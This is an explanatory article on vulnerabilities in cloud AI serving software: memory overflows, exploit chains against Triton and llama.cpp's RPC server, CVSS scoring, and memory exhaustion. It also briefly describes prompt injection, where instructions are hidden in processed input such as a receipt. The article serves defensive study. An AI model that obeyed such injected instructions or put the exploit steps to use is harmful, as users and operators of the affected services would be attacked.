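# Security vulnerabilities of AI systems hosted in the cloud: memory overflows, network attacks and zero-day exploitation

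## How an AI service runs in the cloud and what counts as a vulnerability in it

A cloud AI service is a machine-learning model that runs on computers in a data centre and answers requests over the internet. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and it needs ordinary programs to run it. These programs receive the requests, check keys, unpack images, move data to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, and send the answers back. They have bugs, which attackers exploit. Microsoft (2026) described three intrusions into such systems, in which the intruders sought credentials and, in two cases, also used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

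### One request, from the client to the GPU and back

When a customer sends a photograph of a receipt and asks for the total, the request often goes first to an AI gateway, a program such as LiteLLM that receives requests for several models and holds the keys to them. The gateway checks the customer's key, picks a model and forwards the request, either to an outside provider or to an inference server that the company runs itself. An inference server is the program that loads a model, receives requests and returns outputs. The documentation for vLLM, an open-source inference server, describes its inner workings in some detail.

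vLLM's *Architecture Overview* divides the work among several processes. The API server process receives the web request, which arrives at a route of the Python web framework FastAPI, as hungchun0201, in *Life of a Request in vLLM V1*, traces it. This process turns the question into tokens, the word fragments on which the model operates, and loads the photograph. Sometimes the request contains only a link to the picture, and then the server downloads the file itself. A decoder library expands the compressed file into a grid of pixels, and further code packs the grid into a tensor, a multi-dimensional array of numbers with a declared shape and number type. Marker tokens in the text hold the picture's place.

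All this passes through a socket of the ZeroMQ messaging library to the engine core. Its scheduler decides which customers' requests run together, and it manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. The engine core sends the batch to worker processes, one per GPU, and each worker runs its share of the model through the framework PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA software. New tokens return by the same route to the API server, which turns them into text and streams it to the client. On a typical machine with four GPUs, there are six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

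The programs differ in what they may do and in what an intruder would find there:

| Step | Language | Privileges | Secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Python | Connects to model providers and to its own database | Provider keys, master key, database password |
| API server and image decoder | Python, with decoders mostly in C | Accepts outside data; can send requests into the internal network | The server's API key, download tokens, customers' prompts and pictures |
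| Engine core | Python | Schedules every customer's requests | Cached results from many customers' prompts |
| GPU worker and framework | Python, C++ and CUDA | Opens the GPU and its memory | Model weights |
| GPU driver | Mostly C | Runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system | Potentially everything on the machine |

The secrets spread further than the table suggests. Many are stored in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts and that any code inside the program can read. vLLM's *Security* warns that on clusters managed by the software Ray, vLLM can copy nearly all of these variables from the front process to the remote workers. A storage key meant only for the front end can therefore end up on the GPU machines too.

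### Containers, machines and the division of responsibility

Operators usually run each of these programs in a container, a package that runs apart from others but shares the host's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides one physical host among several virtual machines. If an intruder breaks into a container, a flaw in the shared kernel or the GPU driver can endanger every container on the host, whereas an intruder inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor.

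Careless configuration can break the separation even without such a flaw. One of Microsoft's three cases involved Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. Its operators had made the Docker socket, the channel for controlling the container software, available inside Kestra's container. The intruders used it to read the environment variables of the neighbouring containers.

A program in the cloud also has its own account, called a workload identity. The program typically gets short-lived credentials for this account from the metadata service, which is reached at an internal cloud address. Anyone who can run commands inside the program can often get the same credentials, so the account's permissions limit how far a break-in can spread.

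Cloud providers and their customers share the work of securing all this. A company that rents a virtual machine relies on the provider to secure the building, the hardware and the hypervisor, and secures the operating system, the inference server and the access rules itself. With a managed service, the provider secures more of the layers, but the customer is still responsible for its own code. In May 2026, for example, researchers disclosed BadHost, a flaw in Starlette, the library beneath FastAPI. The flaw lets a malformed web request bypass some login checks. Anyscale, which hosts AI applications, told its customers that its own login check runs before their code and that BadHost does not affect it. Login checks that customers had written into their Starlette or FastAPI applications did not have this protection.

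Volunteers, rather than either party, maintain much of the stack. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) calls this a "responsibility gap", because thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves if Starlette's maintainer had declined to fix the flaw in the library, which was found in an audit that the non-profit OSTIF managed. The same dispute arose over vLLM, which downloads pictures from links that an attacker can point at internal addresses. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* argues against leaving the defence to the software that manages the servers, because that software cannot easily tell vLLM's own requests from those that a user triggered. vLLM now has a setting that limits downloads to approved sites, and the operator has to list those sites.

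### Vulnerabilities, CVE numbers and severity scores

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit. An exploit is the use of a vulnerability, or the code that uses it. Because both definitions depend on what the owner permits, it helps to look for trust boundaries, which are the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a component with more power. Some code must check the data or commands at these points. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes a case in which developers put the trust boundary in the wrong place. One mode of vLLM splits a request with a picture into a preparation step and a generation step. The generation step accepted prepared picture data from the caller as if it had come from the preparation step.

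Configuration can also create a vulnerability. vLLM's API key protects only URL paths that begin with certain prefixes, and at least one other path gives access to the same model without a key. An operator who exposes the server to the internet and relies on the key alone makes the service vulnerable, even though the software works as its documentation describes.

A CVE number identifies a known vulnerability in a public catalogue. The CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026) describes CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in LiteLLM. Users could preview a connection to an outside tool before saving it. The preview request contained a full configuration, including the command to start the tool, and LiteLLM ran that command on its own machine. Anyone with a valid key, even a low-privilege one, could exploit this because the code did not check the user's role. The flaw allowed remote code execution, which means an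 attacker could run instructions on a machine they reached only over the network. Version 1.83.7 fixed it.

The flaw also has a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Red Hat, a software company whose products include LiteLLM, rated it under version 3.1 of the system. An attacker can reach it over the network, with low complexity and low privileges, and needs no action from a victim; the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is high in each case. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives each of these choices a number, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines them:

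- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 (network) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.62 (low privileges) × 0.85 (no victim action) = 2.84
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87, where 0.56 is the value for a high loss
- Base score = 2.84 + 5.87 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8

If the attacker needs no key, 0.62 becomes 0.85 and the score rises to 9.8. Horizon3.ai (2026) confirmed in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that an attacker could use BadHost to bypass LiteLLM's key check and then run commands, and gave the combination a 10.0. A base score covers only one flaw, so neither flaw's own entry shows their combined severity.

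Scorers also have to decide how far the damage spreads. In version 3.1, a flaw can score 10.0 only if the assessor judges that the harm extends beyond the vulnerable component. Red Hat judged that it did not. GitHub scored the LiteLLM flaw under version 4.0, which, as Sophos explains, rates harm to the vulnerable system and to "subsequent" systems separately. GitHub recorded a high loss of confidentiality in subsequent systems, but its total score was 8.7, almost the same as Red Hat's. GitHub's assessment seems better, because LiteLLM holds the keys to other systems.

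Severity is even harder to score for a library. Starlette released its fix for BadHost with a score of 6.5, according to SecWest's *BadHost*, while NixOS's *vLLM* lists the resulting login bypass in vLLM at 9.1. OSTIF thinks the lower figure severely understates the effect on software built on Starlette. OSTIF's view is reasonable, because FIRST defines the base score by the reasonable worst case across different deployments, but whoever scores a library still has to guess what other people have built on it.

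A base score also doesn't indicate whether anyone is attacking. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 8, 2026, a month after the public record appeared, but the base score did not change. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives a 54% estimate from EPSS, a system that forecasts exploitation over the next 30 days, and reports traffic aimed at the flaw on decoy servers as late as November.

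### Flaws in the software and attacks on the model

All the flaws so far are in the code around the model, but other attacks target the model's behaviour. An adversarial input is a picture, sound or text that someone has altered so that the model gives a wrong answer. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as small print on the receipt with an instruction to report a different total. Poisoned training data introduces the fault before the model goes into service. These attacks can produce wrong answers even when the serving software runs as its developers intended, so patching the web server or the decoder does not remove the cause.

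Where the repair is made is therefore a fair test of the kind of problem, but it can give odd results in borderline cases. The CVE Program's *vLLM* (2026) records a flaw in how vLLM merged the channels of a recording into one. Its audio library took a plain average, while the international standard prescribes a weighted one, so the model could receive different audio from what a person would hear. The harm came entirely from the model's input, as with any adversarial input, and involved no crash or foreign code. Yet the developers fixed the flaw with a software update, and it has a CVE number and a severity score of 5.9.

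The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM that resembles prompt injection but is easier to classify. A user could type the marker that normally holds a picture's place, without sending a picture. vLLM treated the typed text as a real marker, tried to look up the missing picture's dimensions, and crashed. The error occurred while the code was calculating input positions, so it did not depend on how the model interpreted the text.

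One kind of attack can also lead to the other. vLLM's optional demonstration tools let a model run code in a container that has no network isolation by default, and an attacker who succeeds at prompt injection could use that code to reach internal services.

### What intruders want from an AI host

Attackers who break into an AI host can gain expensive GPUs, model weights, keys to paid model services, and customers' data. The best evidence that they go after the keys comes from Microsoft's cases. On the LiteLLM gateway, the intruders' code searched the environment variables for passwords and provider keys. It then used the database password it found to copy the tables that hold model settings and the keys the gateway issues to its own users. Microsoft thinks the intruders likely came in through the exposed gateway, and says the evidence is consistent with their combining the LiteLLM flaw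 with BadHost. In RAGFlow, a program that answers questions from a company's documents, intruders altered the application to send them each new provider key a customer entered. They installed no mining software there.

The evidence on GPUs is weaker, because the mining software on the other two systems was XMRig or something similar, tuned for the CPU. Those intruders could have profited from almost any server. Microsoft describes no theft of weights in any of the three cases, possibly in part because weights are far larger than a provider key, which fits on one line. By vLLM's figures, the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up roughly 810 gigabytes.

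### Ordinary software in a new place?

The intruders in Microsoft's three cases didn't need to understand a model, which raises the question of whether AI services have any vulnerabilities of their own. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories about language-model software and sorted them by CWE, a standard catalogue of programming weaknesses. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (turning stored or transmitted bytes back into program objects), with 22 each. The study found no weakness specific to language models. This is good evidence that familiar mistakes are common, but weaker evidence that there are no new ones, because sorting by an existing catalogue tends to yield only the categories already in it.

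*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) based its categories on issues that developers reported. It placed 945 issues under system and software, but 325 of these concerned runtime compatibility, which is a security issue only under a broad definition. It also has separate categories for models and data.

The best evidence for a new kind of vulnerability comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. Their tool sent many valid requests to vLLM and another inference server, SGLang, and varied when the requests overlapped. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers had confirmed 10; only two had CVE numbers. In one, leftover KV-cache data from one request changed the answer to another without causing a crash or an error message, and a filter for malformed input would not have caught it because the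 requests were valid.

Databases and web caches have long mixed up their users' data too, but the mistake is harder to notice in a language model, because a wrong answer caused by a contaminated cache looks much like any other wrong answer. Tests that send one request at a time will miss it. So "peculiar to AI" can mean a new kind of mistake, for which there is little evidence so far, or an old kind that the usual tests fail to catch, which is harder to rule out. Which meaning applies may well differ from one kind of flaw to the next.

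## Memory overflows in model-serving software

A memory overflow is a read or write outside the block of memory that a program has reserved for some data. In AI software, overflows often begin with a tensor whose declared size does not match the memory reserved for it. An overflow differs from running out of memory, where every access stays inside a reserved block. It can do more harm because the bytes beyond the block usually belong to something else.

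### The stack, the heap and the neighbouring bytes

A running program keeps most of its working data in two areas, the stack and the heap. The stack holds each active function's local variables and, near them, its return address, which is where the processor continues in the code after the function finishes. If a function copies forty bytes into a variable with room for sixteen, the extra bytes can overwrite the return address, and an attacker who chose those bytes may be able to choose what the processor runs next.

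The heap holds blocks of memory that the program allocates while it runs, in whatever size it needs. Tensors generally go there because their size depends on the request. The damage from a heap overflow depends on what lies next to the block. It might be part of another customer's prompt or, worse, a pointer, which is a stored memory address that the program will later follow. Heap overflows are therefore less predictable than stack overflows and often harder to turn into a working attack.

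An out-of-bounds read does not change memory, but the program may send the neighbouring bytes to the attacker, which can include keys or memory addresses. In a related error, called use after free, the program frees a block of memory and then keeps using it, although the block may by then hold different data.

### How a 4-gigabyte tensor gets 4 bytes

Many memory overflows start with an arithmetic error. An integer overflow, for example, occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the field that stores it, so the stored value wraps round to something small or negative. stack.watch's *CVE-2026-24210* explains that this becomes critical for security when the program uses the result to decide how much memory to reserve or copy.

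Suppose a request declares a tensor of 2³⁰ + 1 elements, each a four-byte number. The program needs

(2³⁰ + 1) × 4 = 2³² + 4 = 4,294,967,300 bytes.

A 32-bit field holds values only up to 2³² − 1, which is 4,294,967,295. Storing 1,073,741,825 four-byte elements takes 4,294,967,300 bytes, so the size overflows the field, which records 4 instead. The program then reserves four bytes, enough for one element. The element count still fits in 32 bits, so a loop that uses it to copy the data writes one element into the block and the other 2³⁰, over 4 gigabytes of data, past its end.

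A copy that long would normally crash the program, because it soon reaches addresses that the operating system has not assigned to the program. To take control of the program instead, an attacker generally needs the copy to stop early or the program to use some of the damaged data before it crashes.

To prevent the overflow, the program has to check the count before it multiplies. The largest count that fits is (2³² − 1) ÷ 4, rounded down, or 1,073,741,823, and the declared count is two more than that. Checking the product afterwards would miss the overflow, because the product has wrapped to 4, which is a valid size. A 64-bit field makes the limit much higher, but a sender can still exceed it by declaring a shape without supplying the data. A shape of 2³² by 2³² takes only a few bytes to declare, and its element count wraps to zero in 64 bits.

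llama.cpp, an open-source C and C++ program for running language models, had a flaw of this kind in its reader for GGUF, the file format in which it stores models. In 2024 the software company Databricks reported that the reader took a number of entries from the file and multiplied it by the size of one entry without checking that the product would fit. A crafted model file could therefore lead to a small reservation followed by a long series of writes.

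### Why Python does not prevent it

Memory overflows can occur in a server like vLLM even though much of the serving stack is in Python, which is memory-safe. If a program tries to read the tenth item of a five-item list, Python raises an error instead of reading the memory beyond the list. But most of the heavy computation happens in compiled C++ and CUDA code. Python passes tensors to this code, which calculates memory addresses from their shapes and often does not check the shapes again.

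Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, describe this as a broken contract between the Python and C++ layers. The Python code defines which shapes and number types are valid. The C++ code, written for speed, may skip checks on the assumption that those rules have already been enforced. Their example is EmbeddingBag, a PyTorch operation that looks up groups of vectors and combines each group. A second tensor marks where each group begins, and it must be one-dimensional when the input is. The C++ code did not check this, so a tensor with the wrong number of dimensions could reach code that had no valid way to handle it. A tool that examines only one of the two languages cannot find the flaw, because the rule is defined in Python and the check is missing from the C++.

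A 2021 advisory for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, covered several operations that did not check the shapes of their inputs (CVE-2021-41206). The result was a crash or, for some operations, reads and writes on the heap.

The objection holds for code written in Python. For example, an indexing mistake in vLLM's scheduler will usually raise an error. But the core of the "Python backend" in NVIDIA's Triton inference server is written in C++, despite its name.

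### Address randomization and leaked addresses

An attacker who can overwrite a pointer still has to know which address to put there. Operating systems make this difficult with address space layout randomization (ASLR), which places the stack, the heap and the program's libraries at different addresses each time the program starts. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, and after a restart the attacker has to guess again.

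Address randomization weakens once an address leaks, because it moves a library as a whole and leaves its internal layout unchanged. Suppose a function always lies 5,000 bytes from the start of its library. An attacker who learns the function's current address can subtract 5,000 to find the start of the library, then add known distances to find everything else in it. These addresses stay valid until the process restarts. An out-of-bounds read that exposes only a few seemingly harmless bytes can therefore be serious when combined with an out-of-bounds write.

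### The Triton chain of August 2025

Triton can run models from many frameworks, each through its own backend. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how an attacker without a login could combine several flaws in the Python backend. This backend's C++ core exchanges messages with a separate process that runs the model's Python code. They do this through shared memory, a region that both processes can read and write directly. The design depends on outsiders not knowing the region's long random name.

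The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends an oversized request. The backend cannot enlarge its shared region to fit it, and returns an error message that includes the region's full name.
2. Triton lets clients put tensors in shared memory and give the server only the name of the region, which saves copying large amounts of data. The server did not check whether the named region belonged to the client. The attacker registers the backend's private region under the leaked name, and can then read and write it through ordinary inference requests.
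3. The private region contains pointers and a queue of internal messages. By changing a pointer, the attacker can make the backend access memory outside the region. Forged messages offer another way in. Wiz considers that either could lead to full control of the server, but did not publish the details.

The first step corresponds to CVE-2025-23320 (severity score 7.5), which NPAV's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server vulnerabilities overview* describes as a way to exceed the shared-memory limit with a large request. CVE-2025-23319 (8.1) is an out-of-bounds write in the Python backend, and the security site BeyondMachines lists CVE-2025-23334 (5.9) as an out-of-bounds read.

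The first two steps involve no overflow. The leaked secret is a name, which serves a similar purpose to a memory address, and the reads and writes in the second step can stay within the shared region. The mistakes in these steps were an error message that revealed the name and a missing ownership check. Rewriting the backend in a memory-safe language would have fixed neither and helped only with the third step.

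Wiz says only that the chain can "potentially" lead to remote code execution. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) includes an assessment in which CISA recorded no exploitation, but CISA made it on August 6, two days after the disclosure, so it does not cover later attacks.

Better evidence that attackers could take over Triton comes from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working attacks on real software. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes an entry by Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang. A crafted internal message made Triton write past the end of a buffer. Combined with other flaws, this let an attacker who had not logged in run code as root, the account with full rights over the system. The entry makes Wiz's conclusion much easier to believe, though it does not prove the step that Wiz withheld.

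NVIDIA fixed the vulnerability chain in version 25.07, 81 days after Wiz reported it. The next month it released version 25.08, which included fixes for another remote-code-execution flaw and a memory-corruption flaw in the same backend, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*.

### Crashes and takeovers in NVIDIA's later fixes

Short descriptions of Triton's later flaws make it hard to tell whether an attacker can take over a server or only crash it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23328* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an out-of-bounds write that might lead to denial of service. CVE-2025-23319 was also an out-of-bounds write, but NVIDIA listed remote code execution among its possible effects. The difference presumably depends on where the out-of-bounds data is written and how much of it the attacker controls, but neither description gives those details.

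The most severe flaw in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin, which covered eight, was not a memory error. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) describes it as an authentication bypass, meaning that an attacker could get past the login check. A selection of Triton flaws gives an idea of the range:

| Flaw | Error | Worst outcome listed | Score | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23328, September 2025 | Out-of-bounds write | Denial of service | 7.5 | INCIBE |
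| CVE-2026-24173, April 2026 | Integer overflow | Denial of service | 7.5 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-24210, May 2026 | Integer overflow | Denial of service | 7.5 | Lutra Security |
| CVE-2026-24214, May 2026 | Integer overflow in the DALI backend | Code execution | 8.0 | Lutra Security |
| CVE-2026-24207, May 2026 | Authentication bypass | Code execution | 9.8 | Lutra Security |
| CVE-2026-24266, July 2026 | Use after free | Denial of service | 5.9 | INCIBE |

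The scores depend heavily on which losses the assessor expects. A flaw that is easy to exploit over the network, without a key or a victim's help, scores 9.8 if the assessor expects high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the assessor expects only a high loss of availability, the impact part of the CVSS formula falls to 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the total score to 7.5. A flaw rated 7.5 because it only causes crashes could therefore rise to 9.8 if someone later found a way to run code through it.

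The integer overflow in the DALI backend could have full impact, but it scores only 8.0 because the attacker needs an account and some action by a victim. DALI is NVIDIA's library for preparing images and video, so the flaw resembles the media-decoder overflows that affect services accepting uploads.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-24213* (2026) classifies the flaw as an out-of-bounds read but lists code execution as a possible effect, even though a read cannot change memory by itself. Probably either the program then acts on what it has read, for instance by treating stray bytes as a pointer, or the assessor assumed the flaw would be combined with another.

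Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a crash in which bad input raised an error that Triton did not handle. Such a crash takes the service offline, but an unhandled error does not in itself mean that memory was overwritten. A crash after an invalid write is much more worrying, because the same flaw may do something worse with a different input.

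The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026), dated September 9, shows that NVIDIA was still fixing Triton and lists versions up to 26.06 as affected.

### Repeated flaws in llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp has an optional component, the RPC server, that spreads a model's work over several machines. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a way for one computer to run functions on another. A client sends the server descriptions of tensors, and these can include memory addresses on the server. The server therefore has to check every field, because a wrong address leads directly to a wrong read or write.

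Tenable's *CVE-2026-34159* describes a function that, earlier in 2026, skipped all its bounds checks if the field identifying the tensor's buffer was zero. An attacker without a login could then read and write any part of the process's memory. Address randomization did not prevent this, because ordinary RPC commands returned real memory addresses. GCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* includes CISA's assessment that proof-of-concept code existed and that attackers could automate the attack.

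The fix in build b8492 was incomplete. According to *CVE-2026-78147* in the US National Vulnerability Database, it rejected the empty buffer field but did not check two other fields, which specify the operation to perform and its parameters. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes another flaw in the same function. Bad tensor dimensions trigger an assertion, a built-in check that stops the program when a condition fails, so this flaw only crashes the program. The project's issue tracker closed both reports automatically because nobody had responded to them.

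A more serious flaw, CVE-2026-137567, became public on November 26. According to the National Vulnerability Database's description, reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), the attacker first asks the server for the address of a buffer, which it provides as part of its normal operation. The attacker then requests a copy to a destination tensor that has zero elements and an address below the start of the buffer. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the server skips its bounds check for a tensor with zero elements but still performs the copy. The check may have seemed unnecessary because an empty tensor takes up no memory. The copy writes data to a heap address the attacker chooses, which can crash the server or let the attacker run code.

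ThreatRoundup scores the flaw 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0, and Faisal scores it 9.8, probably under the older version. The range of affected builds begins at b11450, long after the repair in b8492, which suggests that a later change introduced the flaw. The project fixed it in build b12658, released on November 24. As of late November nobody had reported exploitation or published a working exploit, so the claim that the flaw allows code execution rests on its description.

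The flaw affects only machines that run the RPC server, a component the project's documentation already called "fragile and insecure". Faisal also cites an analysis that counted it as the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks. Llama.cpp's security problems extend beyond that server. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in the program at that security conference in August, including critical memory-safety flaws. Repairing one field at a time seems unlikely to secure the RPC server as long as clients can send it raw addresses.

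### Testing GPU code for silent overflows

People found most of the flaws above by examining individual servers closely. Researchers have also tried to search machine-learning frameworks systematically. One method is fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for faults.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, aimed their fuzzer at operators, the basic calculations from which a neural network is built. A convolution, for example, slides a small filter across an image. Its output height depends on the input height H, the padding P, the dilation D, the filter size K and the step S:

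output height = (H + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) ÷ S + 1.

An input height of 128 with a padding of 1, a dilation of 1, a filter of 5 and a step of 1 gives an output height of 126. Random values would mostly break such rules, so the framework would reject them before they reached the GPU. The team therefore wrote down 45 constraints for 13 operators, mainly from the documentation, and used a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas. After each solution, the tool excludes the value just used for one parameter, which pushes the solver towards new combinations. It runs each test under NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which detects invalid accesses to GPU memory.

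The tool found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Seven were invalid memory accesses. The paper's conclusion describes most of the 13 as silent memory errors, but its list classifies only five as silent corruption, in which the program continues without an error message. Those five are the most troubling because an operator watching for crashes would not notice them. The developers had confirmed or fixed 12 of the 13.

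One of the PyTorch bugs closely resembles the tensor sum above. The code calculates the element count for a transposed convolution in 64 bits, then stores it in a 32-bit field, which cuts off the upper bits. It uses the truncated count to plan the GPU work, but the GPU code still calculates positions in 64 bits, so some writes land outside the reserved memory. The settings that trigger this are extreme but valid under PyTorch's rules, so a simple filter for malformed input would let them through.

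Li and colleagues also compared their tool with NNSmith, an earlier fuzzer that generates whole neural networks. In five four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 memory errors per run and NNSmith found none. However, NNSmith may have triggered memory errors without detecting them, because it mainly checks for wrong numerical results and the paper does not report running its tests under compute-sanitizer. The comparison also used an old version of PyTorch, released in June 2024.

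None of the 13 bugs was shown to allow a takeover. But according to earlier research that the paper cites, GPUs do not separate writable memory from executable memory as ordinary processors do, so a stray write could alter the instructions the GPU is running. An attacker first has to reach the bug. The step size of a convolution is normally fixed in the model, so a customer who sends a picture cannot change it, but someone who can upload a model to a hosting service can. This makes the bugs more dangerous on such a service than behind a chat interface.

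### Finding missing checks by reading the code

Fuzzing finds a bug only if a test reaches the faulty code and causes a failure that the tool can detect. Static analysis instead examines code without running it. Yang and colleagues built a static analyser, PHOENIX, to address the gap between Python and compiled code shown in the EmbeddingBag example.

PHOENIX uses a language model, GPT-5.4, in several stages. The model first turns 40 past PyTorch repairs and 16 general descriptions of software weaknesses into patterns to look for. It then finds related code in PyTorch and writes a structured record of how a tensor's properties, such as its shape and memory layout, pass from one layer to the next. Finally, it checks whether each layer respects the conditions that the previous one set. Without the step that retrieves real code, 26 of the tool's 43 alarms were false, compared with 5 of 36 for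 the full version.

The other 31 alarms were real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers had confirmed 26 of them and accepted 20 of the team's fixes. Two conventional analysers did far worse. One raised 172 alarms, only one of which was real, and the other raised 218 false alarms. Neither was designed to follow tensors across programming languages, so the comparison is better evidence that a specialised tool is needed than that PHOENIX is a good one.

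PyTorch lets several GPU processes signal to each other through numbered channels in a shared buffer. It checks that each channel number is within range, but a missing pair of parentheses made the limit too high. For a buffer of B bytes and W processes, the number of channels should be B ÷ (4 × W), but the code calculated (B ÷ 4) × W, which is too large by a factor of W². With eight processes, the check would accept channel numbers up to 64 times the true limit, and using a number above that limit could lead to an access outside the buffer. The mistake is visible in the code, but a fuzzer would need a suitable multi-GPU set-up to trigger it.

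The 31 bugs include inefficient algorithms, wrong diagnostic information and unsafe construction of commands, so not all of them are memory overflows. Another bug, a missing depth factor in an address calculation, affects only the backward pass, which runs during training but not when a model answers requests. Because PHOENIX does not run the code, an alarm identifies a mistake but does not establish that an attacker can reach it.

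Yang and colleagues also ran two fuzzers that use language models, TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, on PyTorch. Together these found 20 bugs, only one of which was among the 31 that PHOENIX found. With so little overlap, there is no reason to think that either approach has found most of PyTorch's bugs. If both approaches drew bugs at random from the same pool, an overlap of one would imply a pool of about 620 (31 × 20). That is probably too high, because the fuzzers tend to find bugs with visible symptoms, while PHOENIX tends to find inconsistencies between layers.

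## Memory exhaustion and denial of service

Memory exhaustion can stop a service without any overflow. The program uses each block of memory correctly but keeps reserving more until the machine has none left. No data leaks and no neighbouring data changes, so the attacker gains neither keys nor control. Other people can no longer use the service, which is called denial of service.

The effect of memory exhaustion depends on which memory runs out. If main memory runs out, the Linux kernel kills a process, often the largest one, which on an AI host is likely to be the inference server. If GPU memory runs out, the new CUDA allocation fails and PyTorch raises an error. A server that handles this error may lose only one request, but otherwise the whole server can stop.

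Restarting a crashed server takes time because it has to load the model's weights again. At 5 gigabytes a second, loading the 810 gigabytes of weights for a 405-billion-parameter model takes 162 seconds. An attacker who can crash such a server with one request could keep it offline by sending another every few minutes.

Some crashes do not involve memory exhaustion. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes how a crafted 1×1 pixel image shut down vLLM while it was running an Idefics3-type model. A maximum image size would not have prevented the crash, which happened because the image produced a tensor with the wrong dimensions and vLLM did not handle the resulting error.

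### Four causes of exhaustion

A traffic flood overwhelms a server with many requests that may each be ordinary, but a single oversized input can do the same damage. NVD's *CVE-2025-48956* describes a flaw in vLLM before version 0.10.1.1 that let anyone use up the server's memory with one web request. The attack did not involve the model. It relied on an extremely large header, the part of the request that holds details such as the data format.

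Other requests are valid but take a lot of processing time. vLLM lets a customer require that an answer match a pattern, such as a date format. NixOS lists a flaw in which vLLM set no time limit on compiling these patterns, so a complicated one could occupy the processor for too long. The entry describes the flaw as similar to an earlier one and previously missed. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* covers a similar problem with chat templates, which are small programs that arrange a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM accepted these templates from callers, and they can contain loops.

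The remaining cause is unlimited allocation, where the code does not cap how much it reserves for a caller, so even small requests can add up. This overlaps with oversized input, since a huge picture does harm only if the code decodes it. The causes are still worth separating because they need different fixes. For example, a size check stops a huge header but not a short pattern that takes minutes to compile.

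### How much memory a long prompt needs

Long prompts are the most common costly requests, and many of them are legitimate. For each token, the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, in every layer and for every key-value head. (A head is one of several parallel units that relate tokens to each other.) The size of the KV cache is therefore

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

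A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

which is 320 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). A request of 131,072 tokens needs 40 GiB, or about 43 gigabytes. If a token is about four characters of English, the prompt itself is only about half a megabyte, so the cache is roughly 80,000 times larger than the text.

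Suppose a server has 160 GiB left for the cache after it loads the weights:

| Tokens per request | Cache per request | Requests that fit at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 320 MiB | 512 |
| 8,192 | 2.5 GiB | 64 |
| 32,768 | 10 GiB | 16 |
| 131,072 | 40 GiB | 4 |

Four people who each submit a very long document can thus fill a server that would otherwise handle 512 short questions at once. Generated tokens also take up space in the cache, so a short prompt that leads to a very long answer uses a growing share of it.

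### Paging and admission limits

A simple server would reserve enough cache for the longest possible request each time, because the length of the answer is unpredictable. In the example above, it could run only four requests at once, even if each used 1,000 tokens. Paging avoids this waste by dividing the cache into small blocks and assigning them as tokens arrive. With 16 tokens to a block, each block takes 5 MiB, and a request of 1,000 tokens occupies 63 blocks, or 315 MiB.

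vLLM sets aside one pool of GPU memory for these blocks when it starts. If the pool runs out, the scheduler can interrupt a request, free its blocks and recompute the lost results later. A shortage of cache therefore tends to cause delays rather than a crash, although one customer's long request can then stall another's.

Paging does not reduce the memory needed by a request that actually uses 131,072 tokens. The operator also needs admission limits, which cap the length of each request and the number that run together. Lowering the maximum length to 32,768 tokens would cut the largest request to 10 GiB, but would hurt customers with long documents. Waiting requests also need a limit, because their text and any decoded images take up main memory even before they occupy the KV cache.

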